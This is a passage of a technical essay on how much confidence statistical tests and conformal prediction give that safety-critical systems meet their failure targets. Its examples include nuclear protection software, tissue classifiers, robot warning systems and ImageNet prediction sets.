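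An invented example shows how much frequentist confidence can differ from the probability that a system meets its target. A company builds 10,000 protection systems. A hundred of them never fail, and the other 9,900 have a pfd just above 10⁻³. Each system faces 4,603 test demands. All the good systems pass, and so do about 99 of the bad ones, because each bad system has a 1% chance of passing. An engineer who picks any system that passed can correctly quote 99% frequentist confidence in 10⁻³, but the chance that this system meets 10⁻³ is about one half.

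To get from the test result to a belief about the system, the engineer needs a prior, which means knowing or estimating how common good systems were before the test. For one finished system there is no population to count, so the prior has to express somebody's judgement. Without it, the engineer cannot combine ε and δ.

In the example of the 59 simulation runs, the temperature limit comes from random runs, so the fraction of future runs that exceed it varies from one set of 59 to the next. The pfd of the Sizewell software, by contrast, was a fixed number that did not depend on which tests anyone ran. For the simulation runs, the 5% of doubt is the chance of drawing a set whose limit more than 5% of future runs would exceed. The worst-case rule then holds without a prior, as an average over all possible sets, and gives at most 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025, or 9.75%. The exact average is much lower,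 and the medical and robotic cases use it. With the illustrative pipe break once in 100,000 years, the limit would fail at most about once in a million years, instead of once in two million. The same reasoning applies to a conformal threshold, which also depends on a random draw.

### The prior hidden in 4,602

The missing test comes from using a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failure-free demands, this prior leaves a doubt of (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, as if there had been one more test. For ε = 10⁻³, reducing the doubt to 1% therefore takes 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. The predictive failure probability is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1/4,604, or about 0.0002. The worst-case rule gave 0.011 for the same 99% confidence, about 50 times higher, from identical test results.

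The uniform prior contains a lot of detail that nobody has evidence for, even though it looks pessimistic enough in giving the system only one chance in a thousand of meeting 10⁻³ before testing starts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much that detail contributes. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, then looked for the worst prior that agrees with those three probabilities.

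The claim under test was that the software would handle its next 46 demands without failure, with a probability of about 99%. Supporting that claim takes 4,602 failure-free demands under the uniform prior and 46,861 under the worst prior. The worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a single pfd of about 2.4 in 10,000, which is just high enough to make the claim false but low enough that the software could still pass a long test. So roughly nine-tenths of the shorter test's apparent strength came from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, which was chosen for convenience.

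Failures widen the gap in absolute terms. One failure raises the requirement to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one, and two failures raise it to 13,855 and 75,760. These totals include the failed demands and all the successes before them, and assume that fixing the fault did not improve the software. Salako and Muhammad take this approach from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, which showed that it is more cautious than restarting the count after a repair.

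### What 50 demands can do

The worst-case rule also ignores the fact that a system that fails on every demand would fail the first of 4,602 tests. Bishop and colleagues worked out what an expert can conclude after starting with a single belief and seeing n failure-free demands, while still assuming the worst about everything the belief doesn't specify. This was the start of conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad later generalised.

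The worst prior again has two points, one at ε with weight 1 − δ and the other at a higher pfd, z, with weight δ. Here z is no longer 1. If z were very high, the system would almost certainly have failed a test, and if z were close to ε, it would add little to the probability of failure. The worst z lies in between and falls as the tests accumulate. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0005, it is about 0.02 after 50 tests, and a system with that pfd has a 36% chance of surviving 50 demands.

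The table gives the resulting bound on the predictive failure probability for an expert whose claim is a pfd of at most 0.0005.

| Failure-free demands | 90% confident beforehand | 95% confident beforehand | 99% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00128 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
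| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

A single success removes most of the penalty, and for the most confident expert, ten successes are enough to get below 10⁻³. Under the worst-case rule alone, a target of 10⁻³ would take about 10,200 failure-free demands, even with the split that requires the fewest. The difference comes from the expert's 99% belief, because ten tests only rule out very high values of the pfd and provide almost no evidence about whether it is nearer to 0.0005 or 0.005. That belief must rest on evidence other than these ten tests, or the same successes would be counted twice.

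However many successes follow, the bound can never fall below the expert's original claim of 0.0005, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues regard this as too conservative to reflect what people believe. They suggest that experts who think the system may contain no faults assign part of their confidence to that possibility. The bound after 1,000 demands drops to 0.000032 if 90 of the 99 percentage points are assigned this way, and to 0.00042 if only 10 are.

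Such a belief is plausible for a simple function whose correctness someone has partly proved, but not for a classifier that has already made mistakes on its calibration set. An expert assessing a learned component therefore has to state a belief about very small but non-zero failure rates, and Bishop and colleagues note that people are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions.

Each bound also applies to only one claim. The prior that is worst for the next demand is generally not the worst for the next thousand, so a claim about a system's lifetime needs its own calculation. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about their priors, and conclude that whether a prior is conservative depends on the question.

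### Twelve experts and a margin of one level

To find out what experts' beliefs look like, Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts from several European countries to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts judged it four times, first after a 20-minute presentation, then after asking individually for more information, again after everyone had seen all the answers, and finally after discussing their decisions with each other.

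Apart from the three doubters, the experts as a group were about 90% confident that the system met SIL 2 or better. Their average pfd was nevertheless 0.01, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1, because the small weight they gave to high failure rates pulled the average up. Under the worst-case rule, 90% confidence in 0.01 would give a pfd of 0.109, which is too high even for SIL 1.

The exercise provides little evidence of how accurate experts are, because it involved only twelve people and one system, and nobody knew the true pfd to check their judgements against. Bloomfield and colleagues use it mainly to argue that belief about a pfd is plausibly skewed, like the lognormal distribution they favour. If so, it makes sense that assessors commonly credit a system with SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. For a lognormal distribution that peaks at 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2, the average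 pfd moves into SIL 1 once confidence in SIL 2 falls below about 67%.

Bloomfield and colleagues see the tenfold reduction at Sizewell B as an example of the same practice. They would go further and subtract at least two levels where an argument rests on expert judgement and compliance with the prescribed process. That margin seems sensible, though it is based on the shape of the assumed curve rather than on records of how such systems performed.

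### Tests that repeat one another

All these calculations assume that each test is an independent trial of the kind of demand that will occur in service. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the conditions for this: test inputs must have the same distribution as those in future use, every failure must be detected, and the chance of failure must not depend on what happened before.

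Reactor protection software can come close to this because it reacts to a short burst of measurements and then returns to a defined starting state, but software that runs continuously usually can't. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) discusses a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without failure, more than three times what 95% confidence would require. But the full sequence of inputs between one start-up and the next shutdown has probably never occurred twice, and nobody can show that future sequences will follow the same distribution.

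A small difference in the inputs can be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood describe programs in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode that disables the safety function. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occurs once in 10,000 demands in the new one, it alone accounts for the whole of a 10⁻⁴ pfd target.

Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor suspects that the tests are not independent. They describe the software with two probabilities, its pfd and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the second probability equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

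They imagined three assessors who expect a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ on average, which they give as the target for Sizewell B's hardwired secondary system. Their figure for the software is 10⁻³, in line with the revised safety case. Each assessor sees a 5% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. Under the worst assumptions about those two possibilities, as tests without failure accumulate, confidence in the target at first rises almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, then slows, peaks and falls towards zero.

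This happens because a long run of successes is what we would expect if the tests all repeated each other. A longer run therefore gives more weight to the 5% suspicion that they do, and the worst prior assigns that suspicion entirely to systems that miss the target. The suspicion of alternating results did no noticeable harm.

Total dependence is an extreme assumption, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the decline is much weaker if the software might be free of faults. But the causes they name are realistic. Tests can be easier than real demands and the checking procedure can miss failures, and running more tests of the same kind would not fix either problem.

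A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds that a system that has failed a few times can deserve more confidence than one that has never failed. An isolated failure among many successes proves that the tests do not all repeat the result of the first. The paper also finds that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before testing begins, or even favourable results will eventually reduce it.

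The nuclear industry nonetheless uses statistical testing. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how the operator EDF Energy applies it to devices that contain software. Tests on relays that protect gas circulator motors showed a pfd below 10⁻² with high confidence. The tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

EDF Energy ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each on a device that raises an alarm when strain in a structure changes too quickly. Some failed because the device rounded a time setting to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation did not mention. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests without failures. Littlewood and Wright's more cautious rule would have kept the earlier failures in the count. Either choice can be defended when the cause is so well understood,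 but starting the count again relies on the judgement that the change fixed the problem and caused no new ones.

At a minute per test, the 127,600 demands needed for a predictive failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would take 89 days of continuous running on one device, which is feasible for a protection system. It is less clear that anyone could devise 127,600 demands that truly represent the accidents of a power station.

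### What standards and regulators ask for

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on choosing δ. Bloomfield and colleagues searched its first edition and found no confidence level stated for a SIL itself, only figures for particular kinds of evidence. For hardware, the standard specifies better than 70% confidence in failure-rate data and 70% for operating history. A table on the effectiveness of techniques gives 95% as an example of low effectiveness and 99.9% as high. The annex on software with an operating history gives examples at 95% and 99%.

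The same level of confidence can imply very different probabilities of failure. With the uniform prior, 70% confidence in 10⁻³ takes about 1,200 failure-free demands and gives a predictive failure probability of about 0.0008, which meets the target. Under the worst-case rule, the remaining 30% doubt gives a bound above 0.3, which is too high for any SIL. Something like the first calculation may be fair for hardware with a long record, because engineers know roughly how its failure rates are distributed, but they don't have that knowledge for new software.

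The standard is also inconsistent about whether software should have a failure rate. Ladkin points out that its numerical targets exclude systematic failures, including software failures. But a function that depends on software cannot meet its target unless the software is reliable enough, so Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated to an assessor that software meets such a requirement.

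After Sizewell B received its licence, a study group of the UK's advisory committee on nuclear safety discussed confidence. British regulation already required risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). During the discussions, someone suggested a companion principle requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) that they had achieved the claimed level.

Bloomfield and colleagues defend the idea with the lopsided distributions from their experiment. Further checking may change nothing in the system, but if it removes the tail of high failure rates, it lowers the average pfd and hence the estimated risk. This explains why more confidence is worth paying for but not how much is enough, which under "reasonably practicable" depends on a comparison of costs. By 2011 the nuclear industry had not adopted ACARP as a formal principle, although the regulator's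 safety principles had required independent "confidence-building" since 2006.

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the current guide for inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, the same figure that the experts at Sizewell B could not agree on. Most failure probabilities in the guide are meant as conservative estimates with 95% to 99% confidence, and the guide highly recommends statistical testing to demonstrate them.

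ONR has pressed for such tests. For the protection system of the UK EPR, a later reactor design, the designers proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested looking into 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000. If none fail, 5,000 tests give 99.3% frequentist confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, and 50,000 give the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁴.

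Most numbers in a risk model of the whole plant are best estimates. A research report for ONR warns that including software figures at high confidence can skew the results, making software seem to dominate the risk merely because analysts treated it more cautiously than pumps and valves. After 46,050 failure-free demands, for example, the 99% confidence bound on the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, but the predictive failure probability under a uniform prior is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

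The same report discusses testing to 50% confidence instead, which for 10⁻⁴ would take about 6,900 failure-free demands. That overcorrects, because the expected number of accidents depends on the average failure rate, and a bound at 50% confidence is a median. With a long tail of high failure rates, the average lies above the median, by a factor of 1.4 even under the uniform prior.

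## Tissue classifiers and robot warning systems: one calibration set, many predictions

A hospital that uses conformal prediction normally calibrates its classifier once, then uses the same threshold to produce every later patient's prediction set, perhaps for years. The marginal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it fits a hospital that collects new calibration data before every round of predictions. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, consider such repeated recalibration infeasible in a clinic.

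They used microscope images of colon tissue to measure how much the difference matters. The task was to sort small image patches into nine tissue types, two of which are signs of colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 patches, split part of the remaining data into many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches, and used the rest to measure how often the prediction sets from each calibration set contained the right tissue type. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory guarantees, but 19% of the calibration sets with ten patches gave coverage below 85%. That shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200.

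### Where the 19% comes from

Calculating this figure requires no images. Each calibration score corresponds to the fraction of all future cases that would score lower. If the scores vary continuously, these fractions are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however good the classifier is. The coverage of a threshold is the fraction for the score chosen as the threshold.

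With ten patches and α = 0.1, the rank of the threshold is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest score. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten fractions are below 0.85, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. This matches the experiment.

If the threshold is the kth smallest of n scores, coverage is below some value t when at least k of the n fractions are below t. The probability of this is a sum of binomial terms, which gives the Beta distribution mentioned earlier, with parameters k and n + 1 − k and mean k/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the result this way and adds that ties between scores can only increase coverage. The table gives this distribution for the three sizes in the tissue experiment.

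| Calibration patches | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 43% | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 47% | 1.5% |

The chance of missing the 90% target rises as the calibration set grows. Rounding the rank up gives small sets a little extra coverage on average, and this extra shrinks with more data. Almost half of large calibration sets miss the target, but only by a little.

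Some calibration sets in robotics are just as small. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a filter for a Jenga task on 30 examples with α = 0.1. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) happen to use the same two values as their illustration in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. With these values, the chance that coverage falls below 85% is about 15%, and the chance that it falls below 80% is about 4%.

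Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for one particular calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, which seems too pessimistic. According to the sample-size table in the reactor case, a hospital with 29 patches could use the largest score as its threshold and have 95% confidence in 90% coverage. Its prediction sets would be larger, but it would not need more data. Kladny and colleagues do exempt from their criticism methods designed to give two-probability guarantees.

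### The same distribution at one in 10,000

Suppose a protection function relies on a learned component, every miscoverage is a dangerous failure, and the target is a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the upper limit for SIL 4. Setting α = 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score.

The marginal guarantee holds, but there is a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that none of the 9,999 examples came from the hardest ten-thousandth of cases, and the deployed system then fails more often than the target allows. There is a 14% chance that it fails more than twice as often as allowed, and a 5% chance that it fails more than three times as often.

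A stricter target with a calibration set enlarged to match does not change these odds. For any small α, a calibration set of the minimum size leaves about a 37% (1/e) chance that the system is worse than its target.

### Combining the two probabilities without a prior

Calculating the average miscoverage of a conformal threshold doesn't require a prior, unlike calculating the predictive failure probability of the Sizewell software. When the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores, a new case falls outside the prediction set only if its score is the highest of the n + 1, so the average miscoverage is exactly 1/(n + 1) for continuous scores.

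For 59 samples this gives 1/60, or 1.7%, compared with 9.75% from the worst-case sum of ε and δ. Under the Beta distribution, miscoverage averages 1.4% for thresholds within the 5% bound and 6.6% for the others, whereas the worst-case sum assumes 5% and 100%.

The smaller sample matters for strict targets. With 9,999 examples, the average is exactly 10⁻⁴, whereas the worst-case rule required about 127,600 failure-free demands. An engineer can use the lower figure provided that the calibration cases are independent draws from the operating conditions and the quantity that matters is the expected number of failures.

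### Units that share their luck

The expected number of failures can be a poor guide to how many one manufacturer will see. Suppose a company installs the system with 9,999 calibration examples in 10,000 machines, and each machine faces 100 demands. The expected number of failures is 100. If every machine had its own calibration set (which would take 100 million examples), the total would very probably lie between 80 and 120. With one shared set, every machine has the same threshold, so a poor one affects them all. The company then has a 5% chance of more than 300 failures and a 10% chance of ten or fewer.

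The shared threshold also links otherwise unrelated failures. Before the system enters service, the chance that it fails on a given demand is 1 in 10,000. After one failure, the chance for the next demand is 2/(n + 2), or about 1 in 5,000, because the failure is evidence of a bad threshold. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* gives a Beta-binomial distribution for the number of covered cases in a finite test set, which is wider than the binomial distribution for independent cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution for a finite batch of future cases under the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

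A regulator could reasonably rely on average coverage when approving hundreds of separately calibrated products, because good and bad calibration sets would roughly cancel out. But if one product goes into a million vehicles, they all depend on the same calibration set, so the regulator needs a bound on how bad that set may be.

### A warning system from 30 dangerous situations

Two groups of roboticists have disagreed over which of these guarantees a robot needs. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tune systems that warn of danger, for example when another car is about to come too close. A model predicts where the surrounding cars will go and turns the prediction into a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. The calibration set contains only situations that became dangerous. In a new situation, the system warns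 unless the predicted score is safer than nearly all the scores in the calibration set.

The error here is a false negative, a dangerous situation that sets off no warning. Luo and colleagues show that about 1/α dangerous examples are enough to keep the average false negative rate at or below α (ε in their notation). In practice they recommend about 1.5/α, or roughly 30 examples for a 5% rate. Needing so few examples helps because dangerous situations are expensive to collect. In many of their tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off a warning.

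Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) responded to an earlier version of this work in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They applied the method to a toy problem, using many different training sets and a target false negative rate of 5%. The average rate met the target, but the results varied so much that many individual predictors did not. They argued that a designer with only one training set cannot be sure of getting a good predictor.

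With 30 dangerous examples and a 5% target, the method of Luo and colleagues uses the safest-looking example as its threshold. The false negative rate then follows a Beta distribution with an average of 1/31, or 3.2%. The probability that it exceeds 5% is 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, so about one in five warning systems calibrated this way misses more than 5% of dangerous situations.

Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee by considering a single driver. Most drivers have at most one collision in their lives, so they care about the chance of a missed warning on that occasion. Luo and colleagues concede that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring, because several warnings could fail together, and they suggest insurance as one remedy. They also report that failures were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data. But data collected with one fixed threshold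 cannot show the correlation that comes from sharing a threshold, because a bad threshold raises the failure rate equally throughout the data.

Their better argument is that their method assumes less. It requires each new situation to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but the new situations may resemble one another, as successive moments of the same drive do. The guarantee that Farid and colleagues want assumes independent draws.

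### What the stronger guarantee costs

Luo and colleagues also argue that a PAC-style bound needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, far more than their 1/α. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is loose when errors are rare. At 95/95 it requires about 600 examples, as does the simple correction in the reactor case, while the exact formula requires 59. Adding the second probability therefore about doubles the number of examples needed, from the 30 that Luo and colleagues use to 59.

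Farid and colleagues used much more data. They applied PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of predictors drawn at random from a learned distribution. The bound loosens as that distribution moves away from a prior distribution fixed in advance. For a drone avoiding obstacles, they used 20,000 simulated environments, half to set the prior and half to optimise the bound. The bound on the rate of all wrong predictions, including false alarms, was 12.8%. The measured rate was 10.1% in simulation, and there was one wrong prediction in 15 flights with a real drone.

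For a robot arm grasping mugs, the bound in one setting was 13.0%, and 4 of 30 real trials (13.3%) went wrong. Thirty trials are too few to confirm or refute the bound. The method needs so much data partly because it trains a neural network and certifies it on the same examples, while Luo and colleagues only set a threshold.

Reducing the share of bad predictors is now simple for split conformal prediction with independent data, although Farid and colleagues had called it "non-trivial" in conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* does it by running the ordinary procedure at a stricter level, chosen from the Beta distribution so that the chance of a bad threshold is at most δ.

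The conformal error level has to be fixed before anyone counts errors. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with a plain test on fresh samples, for systems that predict which states a machine can reach. An engineer who counts the errors first and then picks a conformal error level to match has to divide the allowed doubt by n + 1. With 59 samples and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 5% from the plain test and 11% from the conformal method with this correction. Some systems can't fix the level first because a budget limits the size of the prediction set, such as a radio mast that can aim in only a few directions. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts both the average and the PAC-style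 guarantee to that situation.

### Later robots, and the wrong error

Later work on robots has often kept the average guarantee. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), people watched a robot and stopped it when it became unsafe. The system then warns when the robot enters a state close to one where it was stopped. In a simulated drone example that used 25 unsafe flights and α = 0.2, the drone crashed in 52% of flights without the system and in none of 50 test flights with it, although the warning often went off.

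The guarantee multiplies the two rates, just as a risk calculation multiplies the probability of failure on demand by the frequency of demands. At most 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%, of flights become unsafe without a warning.

To save data, Feldman and colleagues use the same unsafe examples to build the detector and to calibrate it. The Beta distribution does not directly apply to this variant, known as full conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that with a poorly chosen score, close to a fraction α of data sets can have zero coverage. Feldman and colleagues repeated a simulated example 1,000 times with 30 unsafe points and found that coverage generally stayed close to the target. Their score therefore seems to avoid this problem, though nobody has proved a bound on coverage for a single data set.

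Some recent monitors guarantee a limit on false alarms, which matter less for safety than missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector for two-armed robots on successful runs only, so α limits the false alarm rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does the same, arguing that people will not use a system that keeps raising false alarms, and states that its calibration doesn't guarantee the detection of failures. Calibrating on successful runs is sensible when failure data are scarce. But a false alarm normally just stops the robot, and a safety target limits missed failures, so a small α for such a monitor is not evidence that it meets a SIL.

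### A Bayesian reading

The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined an astronaut leaving for Mars who is given a confidence statement about "an imaginary population of space vehicles" but would rather know the probability that this vehicle will last. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Snell and Griffiths quote the passage and try to provide that kind of probability for conformal prediction.

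Ten calibration losses, sorted by size, divide all future cases into eleven groups: those below the smallest loss, those between the smallest and the next, and so on up to those above the largest. Nobody knows what share of future cases each group contains, but before the calibration cases are drawn, every way of dividing the whole into eleven shares is equally likely. Snell and Griffiths give each group the worst loss it could have, weight these losses by random shares, and add them up. Repeating this many times produces a distribution for the loss of the system in use.

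The average of that distribution reproduces the ordinary conformal rule, and its 95th percentile gives a stricter one. For prediction sets, where the loss is either 0 or 1, the distribution is the same Beta distribution as before. With 59 scores and the largest as the threshold, the miscoverage is at most 5% with 95% probability, so the required sample size does not change.

Snell and Griffiths tested the stricter rule against conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. In a simulation with only ten calibration examples and a target loss of 0.4, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.9% of 10,000 trials, while the stricter rule did so in 0.11%. They had aimed for a rate of 5%, so the stricter rule was far too cautious here.

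The second test used photographs that contain several objects, with 1,000 calibration examples. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.8% of trials, and the stricter rule did so in 5.1%. With this many examples, the excess is usually small, as with the larger tissue sets. The stricter rule increased the average prediction set only from 2.93 labels to 3.04, so at this sample size a designer has little reason to settle for a guarantee that holds only on average.

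Snell and Griffiths say that their bound holds for any prior consistent with the calibration data, but it needs a further condition. All divisions are equally likely before anyone sees the losses, but a strong prior can make some of them more likely afterwards. In the invented company from the Sizewell case, 99% of the protection systems have a pfd just above 10⁻³. The method gives a system that passes 4,603 tests a 99% probability of meeting 10⁻³, but only about half of the systems that pass actually meet it. The Bayesian reading is reasonable when there is no such background knowledge, so using it still requires asking what engineers knew beforehand.

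### Uneven cases, clusters and wear

Even with a lucky calibration set, the coverage guarantee is only an average over future cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) examines how far miscoverage for particular inputs can exceed that average. For any fraction q, at least 1 − q of inputs have a miscoverage of at most α/q. With α = 10⁻⁴ and q = 0.01, at least 99% of inputs have a miscoverage of at most 1%. This result does not limit miscoverage for the other 1% of inputs.

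For a model calibrated once, Colombo adds an allowance based on Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing that allowance to 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take about 150 million calibration examples. Using the Beta distribution instead would reduce this to about 30,000.

The Beta distribution requires independent calibration cases, and image patches from the same patient are far from independent. In an extreme case, 9,999 patches come from 100 patients and all patches from one patient have the same score. The calibration set then contains only 100 different scores, and the average miscoverage for a new patient is 1/101, about a hundred times the target. Ramos and colleagues measure milder cases by the distance between the true distribution of coverage and the Beta distribution, which limits how far average coverage can move. Dependence among the calibration cases changes the distribution of the threshold.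 The coverage that a given threshold achieves also changes if the new cases change.

Such changes are likely over years of use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists new surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons to recalibrate a robot's monitor. Recalibration matches the calibration data to current conditions, but it also relies on a new random sample. With 9,999 examples and a target of 10⁻⁴, each new threshold again has a 37% chance of missing the target.

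## ImageNet and neural controllers: guarantees met by uninformative sets

The calculations for the tissue classifier counted every miscoverage, where the prediction set omits the right answer, as a failure and every covered case as a success. Counting every covered case as a success is generous, because a designer can always raise coverage by enlarging the sets, up to the useless set that contains every answer. A bound on miscoverage therefore doesn't limit how often the set is too vague to act on.

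### Thirty-two labels for one photograph

In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) tested conformal prediction on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They concluded that the method did not deliver the guarantees that safety-critical applications require, even with the best models of the time. They also derived a simple connection between prediction sets and top-k accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's k best guesses.

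A connection of this kind follows from a short argument. Suppose that each set consists of the classifier's highest-ranked labels. A set can then contain the correct label only if that label is among the top k or the set has more than k labels. Therefore

share of sets with more than k labels ≥ (1 − α) − top-k accuracy.

In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with α = 0.01. The network's top prediction was correct 76.9% of the time, so at least 22% of the sets had to contain more than one label to reach the 99% coverage target. The average set contained 32 labels. Training the network to produce small sets reduced the average to 30 but lowered the accuracy to 72.4%.

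Those figures are dated. Kasa and Taylor already found that larger networks with newer designs did better, and today's classifiers should need fewer labels, but the inequality still applies to them. If a designer wants α = 10⁻⁴ and sets of at most five labels, the classifier's five best guesses must include the right answer in at least 9,999 cases out of 10,000. ResNet-50 needed 32 labels even for an error rate of 10⁻², which as a pfd is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

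Wrong labels in the calibration set also become a problem at such levels. If one photograph in 1,000 is mislabeled, a good classifier will give most of the mislabeled photographs very high scores. With α = 10⁻⁴, the threshold then falls among those scores, and the prediction sets have to include answers to which the classifier correctly assigns very low probability.

Kasa and Taylor applied the same threshold to ImageNet-V2, a collection of new photographs meant to reproduce the original as closely as possible. The average prediction set grew from 32 labels to 51, but coverage still fell from 99% to 97%, so the error rate roughly tripled.

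Small sets can also meet their overall coverage target while covering rare classes poorly. In a collection of plant photographs, 80% of the classes accounted for only 11% of the images. With a 90% target, one network's sets averaged 1.56 labels and met the target almost exactly overall, but coverage was below 90% for 74% of the classes. A method designed to spread coverage more evenly reduced that share to 43%, but the average set grew to 12.4 labels.

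*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) finds a similar limit in a harder task, where the model has to outline an object such as a cell or a vehicle. A set contains several candidate outlines and counts as correct if one of them matches the true outline closely enough. A smaller α requires accepting a looser match. For vehicles, offering several outlines raised coverage from 66.1% to 84.3%, which is still far from any integrity target. The paper concludes that conformal prediction "can certify but not overcome the limits of the underlying model".

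### After a vague answer

The effect of a large prediction set depends on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, a camera might have to stop a factory press when a hand is near the blade. The designer calibrates it on pictures that contain a hand, with α = 10⁻⁴, and in 5% of such pictures the set contains both "hand" and "no hand".

If the press stops whenever the set includes "hand", these vague sets cause no injuries. They may cause many needless stops, because pictures without a hand can produce them too. Suppose the factory avoids these stops by leaving the vague cases to a simpler sensor, which misses one hand in 100. The chance of a dangerous failure is now up to 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006. This puts the system in SIL 3 instead of at the edge of SIL 4, and five-sixths of the 0.0006 comes from cases in which the prediction set was correct.

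In robot navigation, the set can be a region of physical space. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) enlarges the boxes that a vision system draws around obstacles. It gives a PAC-style bound on the probability that, in a new environment, the enlarged boxes contain the obstacles for every robot state considered. A planner can use this guarantee directly by keeping the robot outside the boxes. Higher coverage requires larger boxes, though, and boxes with a large enough margin would fill the room and leave the robot nowhere to go.

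### Counting unsafe runs

Engineers can test a learned controller without prediction sets by simulating the whole system many times. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, did this for three cars that have to avoid each other. A neural network had marked out a region of starting states from which its controller should prevent a collision. Lin and Bansal simulated 3,684,118 random starting states from such a region and found 731 unsafe runs. They concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe.

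This kind of guarantee is uninformative when the certified region is very small. An earlier method accepted only regions with no unsafe runs in the sample. Lin and Bansal allowed some unsafe runs, which enlarged the certified region by about 45% but lowered the guaranteed share of safe starting states from 99.999% to 99.974%. The bound on unsafe starts is then 26 times higher, enough to move it from SIL 4 to SIL 3 if each start counted as a demand. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they could not certify any region at a bound of 10⁻⁴ until they retrained the network on simulated results.

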